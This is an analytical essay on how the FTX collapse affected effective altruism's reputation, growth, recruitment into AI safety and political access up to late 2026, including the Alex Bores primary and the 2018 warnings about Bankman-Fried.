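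Students hardly mentioned FTX either. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers on American campuses spoke to 233 students who had heard of effective altruism. When the students explained what it meant and where they had heard of it, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 the Centre asked university group organisers how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect from it, although one thought this might change in the autumn.

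This is good evidence against a general public backlash, but weaker evidence that nobody's opinion changed. A student who first heard of the idea at a freshers' fair in 2021 and stopped liking it in November 2022 could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning FTX. All the interviews took place before Bankman-Fried's trial put the story back in the news.

A more basic problem with using such polls to measure damage is that they reach almost none of the few thousand people whose opinions matter to a movement that wants to change government policy or hire machine-learning researchers. If there were 10,000 such people in the United States and every one turned against effective altruism, they would make up about 0.004% of American adults, and a poll of 5,600 people would most likely include none of them. Low awareness protected the movement among the public but not among these people,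 who were far more likely to have followed both stories.

People who know about both effective altruism and FTX seem to think less of the movement than people who know only about effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Among those who showed a clear understanding of effective altruism, the average rating of the movement was 4.4 for people who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for people who hadn't. The gap was about the same under a looser test of understanding. A poll in early 2023 had found a difference in the same direction, but with a very wide margin of error.

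At most about a hundred people in the 2025 sample (1% to 2%) had really heard of effective altruism, so the size of the gap is uncertain. FTX may also not have caused it, since people who remember a bankrupt crypto exchange tend to follow business and technology news, where they will have read other criticism of the movement. Still, this comparison is the most direct test for reputational damage, and its result was consistent with such damage more than two years after the collapse.

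Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of AI researchers, government officials or large donors. A reader of the Centre's summary of its polling in June 2023 asked whether anyone planned to study technology workers in the San Francisco area, machine-learning researchers or academics at leading universities, and the Centre's interim head knew of no plans to do so. Rethink Priorities surveyed some educated and well-informed Americans in early 2023, but they are a much broader group than the staff of an AI laboratory or a Senate office.

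The remaining evidence is testimony. Some people who worked on policy said that FTX had unusually alarmed their colleagues. The Centre's interim head found this plausible but suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how closely outsiders followed the movement's troubles. One community organiser was almost certain that the movement had lost credibility with people it needed, because friendly organisations had said outright that they didn't want to be publicly associated with it.

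Fundraisers for projects inside Effective Ventures described a milder reaction among large donors. They said the biggest effect by far was the loss of FTX's own donations. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. These fundraisers knew the donors well but could report only on those still talking to them. In mid-2023 the Centre guessed that donations to particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for community work had suffered mildly to moderately.

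### How much of the decline FTX caused

FTX's collapse is the best explanation for a change that began in November 2022. Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value over the preceding year, and American inflation had been high since 2021, so neither explains a change that began that month. A fall in crypto prices might make donors give less, but it would not stop people from using a forum.

The clearest sign of the damage is that EA Funds had only 6% more donors in December 2022 than in November, compared with an average of 36% more in the previous five years. The other scandals of that winter had not yet broken, and cuts in staff or advertising had had little time to take effect, though some organisations had already gone quiet on their lawyers' advice. People who would normally have given at the end of the year seem to have decided not to, or at least not through EA Funds.

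From January 2023, the effects of FTX are harder to separate from those of other controversies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work had influenced many longtermists, apologised for an offensive email he had written in the 1990s, and many readers thought the apology inadequate. Members then learned of sexual misconduct by a prominent figure and argued over how the Centre had handled it. They also argued over the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford, as a conference venue. These controversies might have done some harm without FTX, but the people who heard about them were already wondering what else their leaders had missed.

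Comparing later years with 2022 also makes them look worse because publicity peaked that year. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism, in August 2022, and journalists wrote about it widely. The movement's main website had received between 10,000 and 20,000 views a month for five years. It received about 50,000 in October 2022 and about 90,000 in November, when many visitors presumably came to read about the scandal. By February 2023 monthly views had fallen to 37,000, still well above normal.

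Web traffic is therefore a poor measure of goodwill, and search terms are more revealing. In early 2022, only one of the 19 searches Google linked most closely with "effective altruism" was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult" and four directly about FTX.

The collapse also removed a major funder, and several organisations, including the Centre, paused or reduced their outreach. A newsletter that nobody promotes will gain fewer readers even if its reputation is undamaged. EA Global attendance fell by a fifth in 2023, but this is also hard to attribute to reputation, because the organisers choose whom to admit and less money was available for travel. Todd had heard by April 2023 that applications seemed unaffected.

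Why the movement shrank matters for the portfolio argument. If it shrank because a donor went bankrupt, an honest failure would have done much of the same damage. If it shrank because people stopped trusting it, the damage came from the fraud and the movement's association with it. The published figures mix the two causes. Some of the lost growth was also deliberate. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Stewardship* states that in 2024 the Centre "explicitly deprioritized" growth while it rebuilt its foundations.

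These figures give a rough check on the earlier example of a risky bet, in which one scandal destroyed 20% of the value of everyone else's work. EA Funds had lost about 20% of its monthly donors by September 2023, and new pledges to Giving What We Can fell by more than that. But across a wider set of giving organisations, the number of donors was projected to fall by only 4% in 2023, after a 7% fall in 2022, and donations from smaller donors were projected to rise by 24%. A 20% loss therefore looks plausible for organisations that relied on the movement's name to attract new people, but much too high for the movement's charitable giving as a whole.

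### Whether fewer people went into AI safety

The available figures show growth in AI safety. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds that makes many AI safety grants, rose from 391 in 2021 to 824 in 2022 and a projected 1,045 in 2023. The number of well-rated posts about AI on the LessWrong forum rose from 552 in 2022 to a projected 1,113 in 2023. Readership of Wikipedia's articles on AI safety and on the existential risk from advanced AI tripled, while readership of its article on effective altruism fell by about a quarter.

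Universities offer the most direct comparison between effective altruism and AI safety, though the evidence comes from only a few places. In the Netherlands, the number of students completing a university group's introductory course on effective altruism fell 27%, from about 291 in 2022 to about 212 in 2023. The organiser who reported these numbers on the Effective Altruism Forum had heard from colleagues that there was far less interest in effective altruism programmes but a lot in AI safety ones. The count excluded people who took AI safety courses, so some students may have chosen those instead.

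A first-year organiser at another university reported that about 200 people came to the group's stall at a clubs fair, and only one came to attack it, calling effective altruism a way for rich people to feel good while they did harm. Later, another student club withdrew from a joint event after its members raised concerns about the movement. The club didn't explain those concerns, so the organiser could only guess that FTX had caused them. University groups in Sydney also struggled, but in large part because fewer students were coming to campus after the pandemic.

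People still wanted to run university groups despite the bad publicity. Applications to Open Philanthropy's fellowship for university organisers were on course to rise slightly in 2023, from 265 to 280. But organisers are few and committed, and FTX probably bothered them less than it bothered the students they hoped to recruit.

Stephen McAleese, who writes on LessWrong, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of roughly 40% a year. Both totals involve guesswork about who belongs in the field, and he may have found more organisations the second time. But the errors would have to be very large for the field to have shrunk.

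This evidence doesn't rule out that FTX drove people away from the field, since the interest that followed ChatGPT could have hidden the loss. If the number of new recruits would otherwise have doubled in a year and FTX drove away one in ten, the number would still have risen by 80%. A researcher could look for the loss by comparing universities where effective altruists ran the AI safety courses with those where computer scientists did, but nobody appears to have done so.

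There are reasons to think any such loss was small. In the December 2022 survey, members who gave higher priority to long-term causes, including AI risk, had fewer concerns about the movement after FTX than other members and were less likely to want to distance themselves from it in public. The scandal seems to have weakened the attachment of members interested in global poverty more than that of members interested in AI. Students who disliked the movement could also now enter the field through university laboratories, AI companies and courses that did not use the effective altruism label.

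Funding was the more obvious constraint on the field. The Long-Term Future Fund funded 42% of applications in 2022 but was on course to fund only 26% in 2023, when it had more applicants and less money. The rate had been 25% in 2021, so the drop was closer to a return to the earlier rate than to a collapse, but it still hurt people who had planned careers around the funding available in 2022. AI safety presumably lost some applicants to other jobs because a funder had disappeared, regardless of what they thought of Bankman-Fried.

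### The recovery of 2025 and 2026

The movement began to grow again in 2025, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set out to expand it. The Centre's *CEA is growing again* reports that participation in its programmes rose by 20% to 25% that year at every level of involvement, after two years of moderate decline. The Centre had aimed for only 7.5% to 10%, and its *Building sustainable momentum* adds that it beat this target without spending more.

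Whether this was a full recovery depends on how far participation had fallen. If it had dropped by 10% in each of 2023 and 2024, a 22% rise would have returned it to almost its 2022 level. The movement would still be three years behind, because it had been growing fast before FTX. The figures also cover only the Centre's own programmes, and the Centre has an incentive to present them favourably.

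People who had firmly decided that effective altruists were dishonest would not have come back just because the Centre changed its strategy. The fast rebound suggests that either the distrust had faded by 2025 or much of the decline in 2024 came from a lack of effort. Neither explanation seems to fit the permanent distrust in Tirole's model. Growing concern about AI probably helped too, since it gave newcomers a reason unrelated to crypto to look up the movement.

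Memory of the scandal was fading by early 2025, when 16% of American adults had heard of FTX and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried, both slightly lower than in the summer of 2024. Rethink Priorities found that 65% to 70% of the few people who knew effective altruism well enough to describe it viewed it positively, and 20% to 28% negatively. When people who had never heard of it read a short description, 57% liked the idea and 7% disliked it.

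That last result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the description did not mention FTX and was about using evidence to find the best ways of doing good, which few people would object to. The share who responded positively had also fallen slightly since the previous year, most noticeably among Republicans.

By the autumn of 2026, effective altruism was more prominent than it had been since the collapse, largely because critics in politics and the technology industry were attacking its views on AI. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, FTX badly damaged a movement that had grown steadily until 2022. Zach Robinson, who now runs the Centre, told AFP, "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. He also said it would be false to equate effective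 altruism with AI safety, the cause it currently emphasizes most, because global health still receives much more of the movement's money.

*The Economist* put the movement on its cover that month as "this century's biggest idea", according to *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). Peter Singer is the Australian philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire the movement. He also cites the magazine for the claim that most people familiar with effective altruism's ideas support it. Singer is not a neutral source, and he gives neither the percentage nor the number of people polled, but the claim is consistent with the 2025 survey. Like the survey, it leaves out people who have never heard of the movement and offers little evidence about the views of the specialists whose opinion matters most for AI policy.

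Even hostile writers accepted that the movement had recovered its influence. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused Silicon Valley's elite of adopting the movement to justify their own wealth and power. Such complaints have little to do with stolen deposits, and some would have been made just as strongly if FTX had never existed.

The movement is still associated with FTX, though, and its own members can renew that association. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud, recently took an administrative job at Manifund, a fundraising organization in the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Manifund hired her "against considerable uproar", and appears under a photograph of her leaving court in 2023.

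## What happened to political access

Bankman-Fried funded charities and was also one of the largest donors in American politics in 2022. Some of his political spending promoted a cause that effective altruists cared about. When FTX failed, effective altruists lost the money and risked losing political access, meaning the willingness of lawmakers and officials to meet them, take their advice and be seen doing so.

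### Protect Our Future and the pandemic campaign

Most of the relevant money went through Protect Our Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, but they may not give the money to candidates or coordinate with them, so they mostly buy their own advertising. Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC* reports that Protect Our Future raised about $28.5 million, including $27 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive. It supported 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries.

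The stated aim of Protect Our Future, the super PAC, was to prevent the next pandemic. Effective altruists work on that too, but it is a separate cause from AI safety, which had almost no election money behind it in 2022. Protect Our Future worked alongside Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by Sam Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabe. The two groups shared funders and staff, according to City & State's *A cryptocurrency billionaire is spending big in New York congressional primaries* (2022), and the super PAC considered the lobbying group's endorsements when deciding where to spend.

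The brothers turned to elections after Senator Joe Manchin blocked a large spending bill that they had hoped would pay for pandemic prevention, according to a report in Puck, a news site, excerpted on Election Law Blog. Their lobbying group put $12 million into a California ballot initiative, and the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, added $9.5 million. The brothers also set up the super PAC to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemics first.

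Some critics suspected Bankman-Fried of a business motive. In June 2022 he co-hosted a fundraiser for Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman. Bankman-Fried's spokesman praised Torres's record on vaccines and protective equipment, but The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022) pointed out that Torres was also an outspoken supporter of crypto. Both motives may have been real, and lawmakers who met the movement's pandemic lobbyists could not easily tell which one they were dealing with.

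The committee spent by far the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Willamette Week (2022) counted $11.4 million of spending on his behalf, a record for a single PAC in a House primary. Lower counts of about $10.5 million seem to leave out what the committee spent against an opponent. Justice Unites Us, a new group for Asian Americans in politics, also ran an $846,000 campaign for Flynn, who is white. Protect Our Future supplied the money for that campaign, but voters did not learn this until after the primary. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative.

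Flynn lost in May 2022, before anyone outside FTX knew of the fraud, but the money behind his campaign had still hurt him. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published three weeks before FTX stopped withdrawals, describes how expensive television advertising and talk of crypto influence made local people suspicious of a man few of them had met. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Some of the distrust of the movement's political money therefore predates the scandal.

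### What became of the money and the people who took it

In May 2022, Bankman-Fried suggested he might spend far more, between $100 million and $1 billion, on the 2024 elections, though by October he was calling that a "dumb quote". After FTX collapsed in November, he had no money to spend. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main source of funding, and the California initiative never came to a vote.

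Pandemic preparedness fared better after FTX's collapse than the organisations that had promoted it. In December 2022, a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Congress passed a set of pandemic reforms and created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. The reforms were much smaller than the plan the Bankman-Fried brothers had lobbied for, but that plan had failed before anyone doubted FTX's accounts.

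Far more politicians had taken FTX money than had ever dealt with the movement. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel* (2026) repeats the outlet's earlier finding that 196 members of Congress, more than a third, had received support from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives. One of those executives, Ryan Salame, gave $12 million to his own committee, which backed only Republicans. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking campaign finance law, among other charges, and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison.

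Many politicians gave the money they had received to charity. The bankruptcy estate warned that this would not protect them from a claim, and in February 2023 it wrote to recipients asking for the money back. Candidates who had been helped by a super PAC usually had nothing to return, because the committee had bought the advertising itself, and they kept the benefit. Jonathan Jackson and Nikki Budzinski, two Illinois Democrats who won primaries with Protect Our Future's help, took their seats in the House in January 2023.

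Voters and colleagues do not appear to have done much to punish the politicians FTX executives supported. The executives had supported so many people in both parties that neither party could attack the other over it without facing the same criticism. An attack made more sense in a primary, against a candidate whose rivals had not received such support.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, ran for the New York State Assembly in 2022. That summer, The Intercept reported that Gabe Bankman-Fried had co-hosted a fundraiser for him. Bores, who had no part in the FTX fraud, won the seat on 8 November, the day FTX stopped withdrawals.

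In 2025 Alex Bores got the RAISE Act through the New York state legislature. The law requires large AI companies to run safety checks on their models and publish the results, and Bores (2026) calls it the strongest AI safety law in the country. He then entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan.

Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million to support politicians friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2025, the network named Bores as its first target.

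The first advertisement ran in December and cost nearly $120,000. It was mostly about regulation, claiming that Bores's bill would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and that New York would lose jobs. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* also quotes the advertisement's line that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". The narrator then asked whether that was who should be shaping AI safety for children.

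The next advertisement dropped Bankman-Fried and attacked Bores for his time at Palantir. City & State (2026) put its cost at $326,000 and reported that Bores had sent the group a letter demanding that it stop making false statements. Bores says he left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

In March 2026 the group's affiliate Think Big brought up Bankman-Fried again in a mailing to voters. It wrote that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress" and that Bores had received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried. CoinDesk confirmed that amount from state filings. Bankman-Fried's committee had helped only two candidates for state office in New York, Bores and the lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado.

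The mailing was accurate about 2022 but misleading about 2026, when Bankman-Fried was in prison and the large sums behind Bores came from elsewhere. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Election filings reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First another $1 million. FTX had once owned a stake in Anthropic, but that is little reason to call the company's leaders Bankman-Fried's friends.

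### What the primary can and cannot show

Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won 39% of the vote and finished about four points ahead. Counts of the spending differ, mainly because some include more groups than others.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | For Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, six days before the vote | More than $10m, with $3.5m more pledged | $7.6m | Not given |
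| NOTUS, after the vote | About $13m, from Public First's network | About $8m | $10m |
| Rogelberg, after the vote | $19m, from all pro-safety super PACs | $8m | $10m |

The earliest figures come from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, made the pledge. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, was the source of the $10 million for Lasher, according to both NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

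AI groups backing Bores outspent those opposing him by more than two to one, and he still lost. With Bloomberg's money included, the totals were almost equal, at $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the Bankman-Fried attack, because most of the money on both sides paid for other messages.

Lasher also had advantages that had nothing to do with AI. He had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Both Nadler and the state's governor endorsed him, and observers expected him to win. Voters who wanted AI regulation had no reason to avoid him. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you".

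The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin sided with Bores, though, and little-known candidates often gain support as a primary approaches.

On the other hand, the result was so close that the Bankman-Fried material would account for the whole gap if it moved slightly more than 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher. A campaign could measure the effect by sending the mailing to randomly chosen streets and comparing the votes, or by showing the advertisement to half of a survey sample. Neither side has published such a test, so the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown.

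Other politicians may have taken a lesson from the race anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that spending of this kind is partly a signal to politicians elsewhere. State legislators considering whether to write an AI bill in 2027 now know that they may face millions of dollars of attack ads, which could bring up an old donation. But Bores's opponent backed the same law as Bores and won. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate.

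### The attacks of September 2026

In the Bores race, Leading the Future named Bankman-Fried but did not mention effective altruism, which hardly any voters had heard of. When the Trump administration began attacking the movement that autumn, it named effective altruism but not Bankman-Fried.

The dispute began when leading figures in AI called for slower development. President Trump dismissed their fears, telling Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reports. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the American military, according to Forlini.

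A week later Axios obtained a memo circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. He wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of putting foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". He also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

The memo's main human target was Dario Amodei. It described him as one of the people who had built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The memo titled its section on these ties "The Anthropic knot". Its account of the history is poor, since Amodei did not found effective altruism, but the personal connections exist, and critics could have found them without FTX.

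The memo mentions Bankman-Fried only in passing. Curi and Caputo describe him as the movement's most notorious grifter and note that the memo's author made sure to mention him but did not connect him to the other complaints. This is odd if FTX was the reason for the hostility, since a memo meant to discredit effective altruism could have opened with an $11 billion fraud instead of shrimp.

### Anthropic's distance from the movement

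Anthropic's leaders had been trying to separate the company from effective altruism well before the memo. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired*, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who works on the document on how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member.

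These statements show that people running a large AI company see little benefit in the label, but not how much of that is due to FTX. The company had other reasons to keep its distance. For example, it had customers who had never heard of the movement, and directors with ties to the movement had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. By the time of the memo, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Curi and Caputo call the attacks a worry for its investors.

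The distancing did not persuade the critics either. People who already disliked Anthropic gave more weight to the marriage of Amodei's sister than to his denial. One senior official said the White House had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". This was a real loss of access, but the official gave a personal reason for it, and other sources in the story mentioned Amodei's politics and the number of Democrats at his company.

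### Whether critics would have attacked without FTX

The reasons that opponents give in public are an imperfect guide to their motives, but they can be compared.

| Critic | Main complaints | Use of Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, in statements to the press | State rules would hold back American companies; the country needs one national standard | None |
| Leading the Future, in advertising against Bores | State rules, lost jobs, his work at Palantir | Named in the first advertisement and a later mailing |
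| Trump and the Defense Department | AI risk is a hoax; regulation would help China | None in the best-known statements |
| Author of the White House memo | Strange values, ties to Anthropic | A passing mention |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | A small group of donors manufactures fear of AI | One of several donors |
| David Strom, conservative columnist | Anthropic and safety groups are a single clique | The centre of the argument |

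Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, was reason enough for Leading the Future to campaign against him. When the group announced the campaign, it called the bill "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" American companies, Gizmodo reports. Kovacevich traces the group's creation to Anthropic's support for state AI laws and doubts that any of this would have happened without that support.

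The group's other choices make it hard to believe that it objected to Bankman-Fried's money in principle. In May 2026, two months after its mailing about Bores, it endorsed House Democrats Ritchie Torres and Rob Menendez, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Protect Our Future had backed both in 2022. The pro-safety side was no stricter. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a pro-safety committee spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, another of Protect Our Future's candidates.

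Technology investors had used the same methods against people with no tie to effective altruism. In 2024 Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC, spent heavily against politicians sceptical of crypto, and many observers credit it with unseating Senator Sherrod Brown. Grigera Naón (2026), in *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, notes that Leading the Future shares some of Fairshake's leaders, who said they would run whatever campaign worked best. Without FTX, they would presumably have run more advertisements about Palantir.

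The administration's reasons also don't depend on FTX. Scribner reports that it argued slowing down would let China win the race to build advanced AI. Forlini adds that officials feared for a stock market that AI shares had driven up, and that the movement was an easy political target because about 70% of its members lean left. Some of the online hostility may also have been paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers whom sponsors had probably paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers".

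Bankman-Fried's name matters more to critics who claim that the AI safety field is a front for rich donors. Sacks calls the field the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November 2025 he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the crypto founder Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025). Without Bankman-Fried on that list, critics could make almost the same argument about concentrated funding, but they would lose the suggestion that the money was dirty.

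Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, uses the scandal most heavily. He notes that Bankman-Fried led a funding round for Anthropic in 2022, and compares Amodei's calls for AI regulation with Bankman-Fried's lobbying for crypto rules. The investment is a fact, but it is little evidence of whether the proposed rules are good. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes a more serious version of the charge. It treats the fraud as a sign that "earn to give" can lead people to let the ends justify the means, and makes a separate complaint that a movement which began with global poverty now promotes fear of AI.

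The timing also suggests that FTX did not cause the attacks. If it had, they should have been at their worst in 2023, when Bankman-Fried's trial was in the news. The large campaigns came in 2025 and 2026, after states had begun to pass AI laws and company leaders had called for a slowdown. Most likely, opponents of regulation would have attacked both Bores and the movement anyway, and FTX gave them one more criticism to make. That criticism was probably most useful with ordinary voters, who were far more likely to know Bankman-Fried's name than the movement's.

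Such a contribution still does harm. Bores had to answer for a donor he had last dealt with as a first-time candidate, and his allies spent money on replies that they could have used elsewhere. The harm also fell on someone voters knew for his work on AI safety, which makes the Bores race the clearest known case of the scandal affecting that field in politics.

### AI safety policy since the collapse

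If FTX's collapse made politicians less willing to meet people worried about AI, the effect is hard to see in what governments did next. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. California passed a safety law for the largest models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

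An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, is a better test because it involved an organisation that had taken FTX money. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Four months earlier, FTX's new managers had gone to court to get the centre's records. The legislature still passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it was too broad and might stifle innovation.

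Members of both parties in Congress are interested in AI safety. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party should not wait for the 2028 election to act. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, argues in a companion essay that his party can help America win the AI race safely.

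Public opinion gives lawmakers a reason to listen. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Rogelberg cites both polls.

By the midterm elections in November 2026, the industry had lost its advantage in money. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), AI-focused super PACs spent $27.9 million on the industry's side that season and $44.4 million on the other. The $44.4 million is well above what Protect Our Future raised in 2022, though it came from different donors and went to a different cause.

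Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that pro-safety groups "won big" on election night and industry groups did poorly. He reports that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina, and expects members of Congress to fear it less. He now thinks that early in 2027 Congress will probably pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, though Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim writes for Transformer, an AI policy publication, and was once head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he is not neutral.

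The results are also less impressive than they look, because Democrats won by a landslide, which would have improved the record of any group that mostly backed Democrats or opposed Republicans. Hashim himself thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but larger shares said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

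Some of the most successful groups had little in common with effective altruism. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Gage classes both groups as populist, separate from the AI safety faction. Tomorrow Together backs limits on data centres as well as on AI. A congresswoman may now want AI rules because her constituents are angry about electricity bills or worried about their children, and she can get drafting advice from people with no connection to the movement.

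This is good evidence that the AI safety field kept its access to politicians, but much weaker evidence that effective altruists did. Growing alarm about AI could have hidden a loss of political influence, as it could have hidden losses in recruiting. Nobody has published a count of how often congressional offices refused meetings, or government employers rejected applicants, because of ties to the movement. Those decisions leave few records, and the people who made them had little reason to explain them.

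The Trump administration's hostility to effective altruism has not stopped it from working on the risks that effective altruists worry about. In October 2026 a government body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of the models. Hashim and Irwin report that the force put Emil Michael in charge of setting up a system for reporting AI incidents. A month earlier, he had called the thinking behind AI safety dystopian.

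## Ways to limit the shared cost, and what they cost

More than four years before FTX failed, people who had worked with Bankman-Fried told leaders of effective altruism that he was dishonest. FTX did not exist yet, so they could not have known of a fraud there. Their warnings are a good test of the safeguards a movement might adopt, because a safeguard has to work with what people know at the time.

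### What Alameda's staff told the movement's leaders

In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting in Berkeley and asked him to resign. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), they had prepared a document in which they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. He refused the next day, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

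Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Early executives believed Bankman-Fried had agreed to keep only 40% control of the company, but two people said he had registered himself as its sole owner.

Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who later became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Mac Aulay reportedly said that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had broken his promise about ownership and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Other sources said the leaders considered the dispute an ordinary start-up squabble. Bouscal said that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. Bankman-Fried left the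 board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the Centre did not explain why. The week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported on the doubts about him.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while Effective Ventures was investigating, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill gave his fullest reply a year later, in an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). He said he had taken no side and had mostly been in touch with the people who left. Each side blamed the other, and he concluded that Alameda would probably fall apart. He said he did not remember threatening anyone, though he acknowledged that the conversation had been heated. He had since contacted the person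 concerned, who, he said, did not think he had meant to intimidate them. MacAskill remembered arguing about something else.

He also said that some of the people who left later changed their minds. FTX was thriving by then and had well-known investors, so they decided they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. Some traded on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there.

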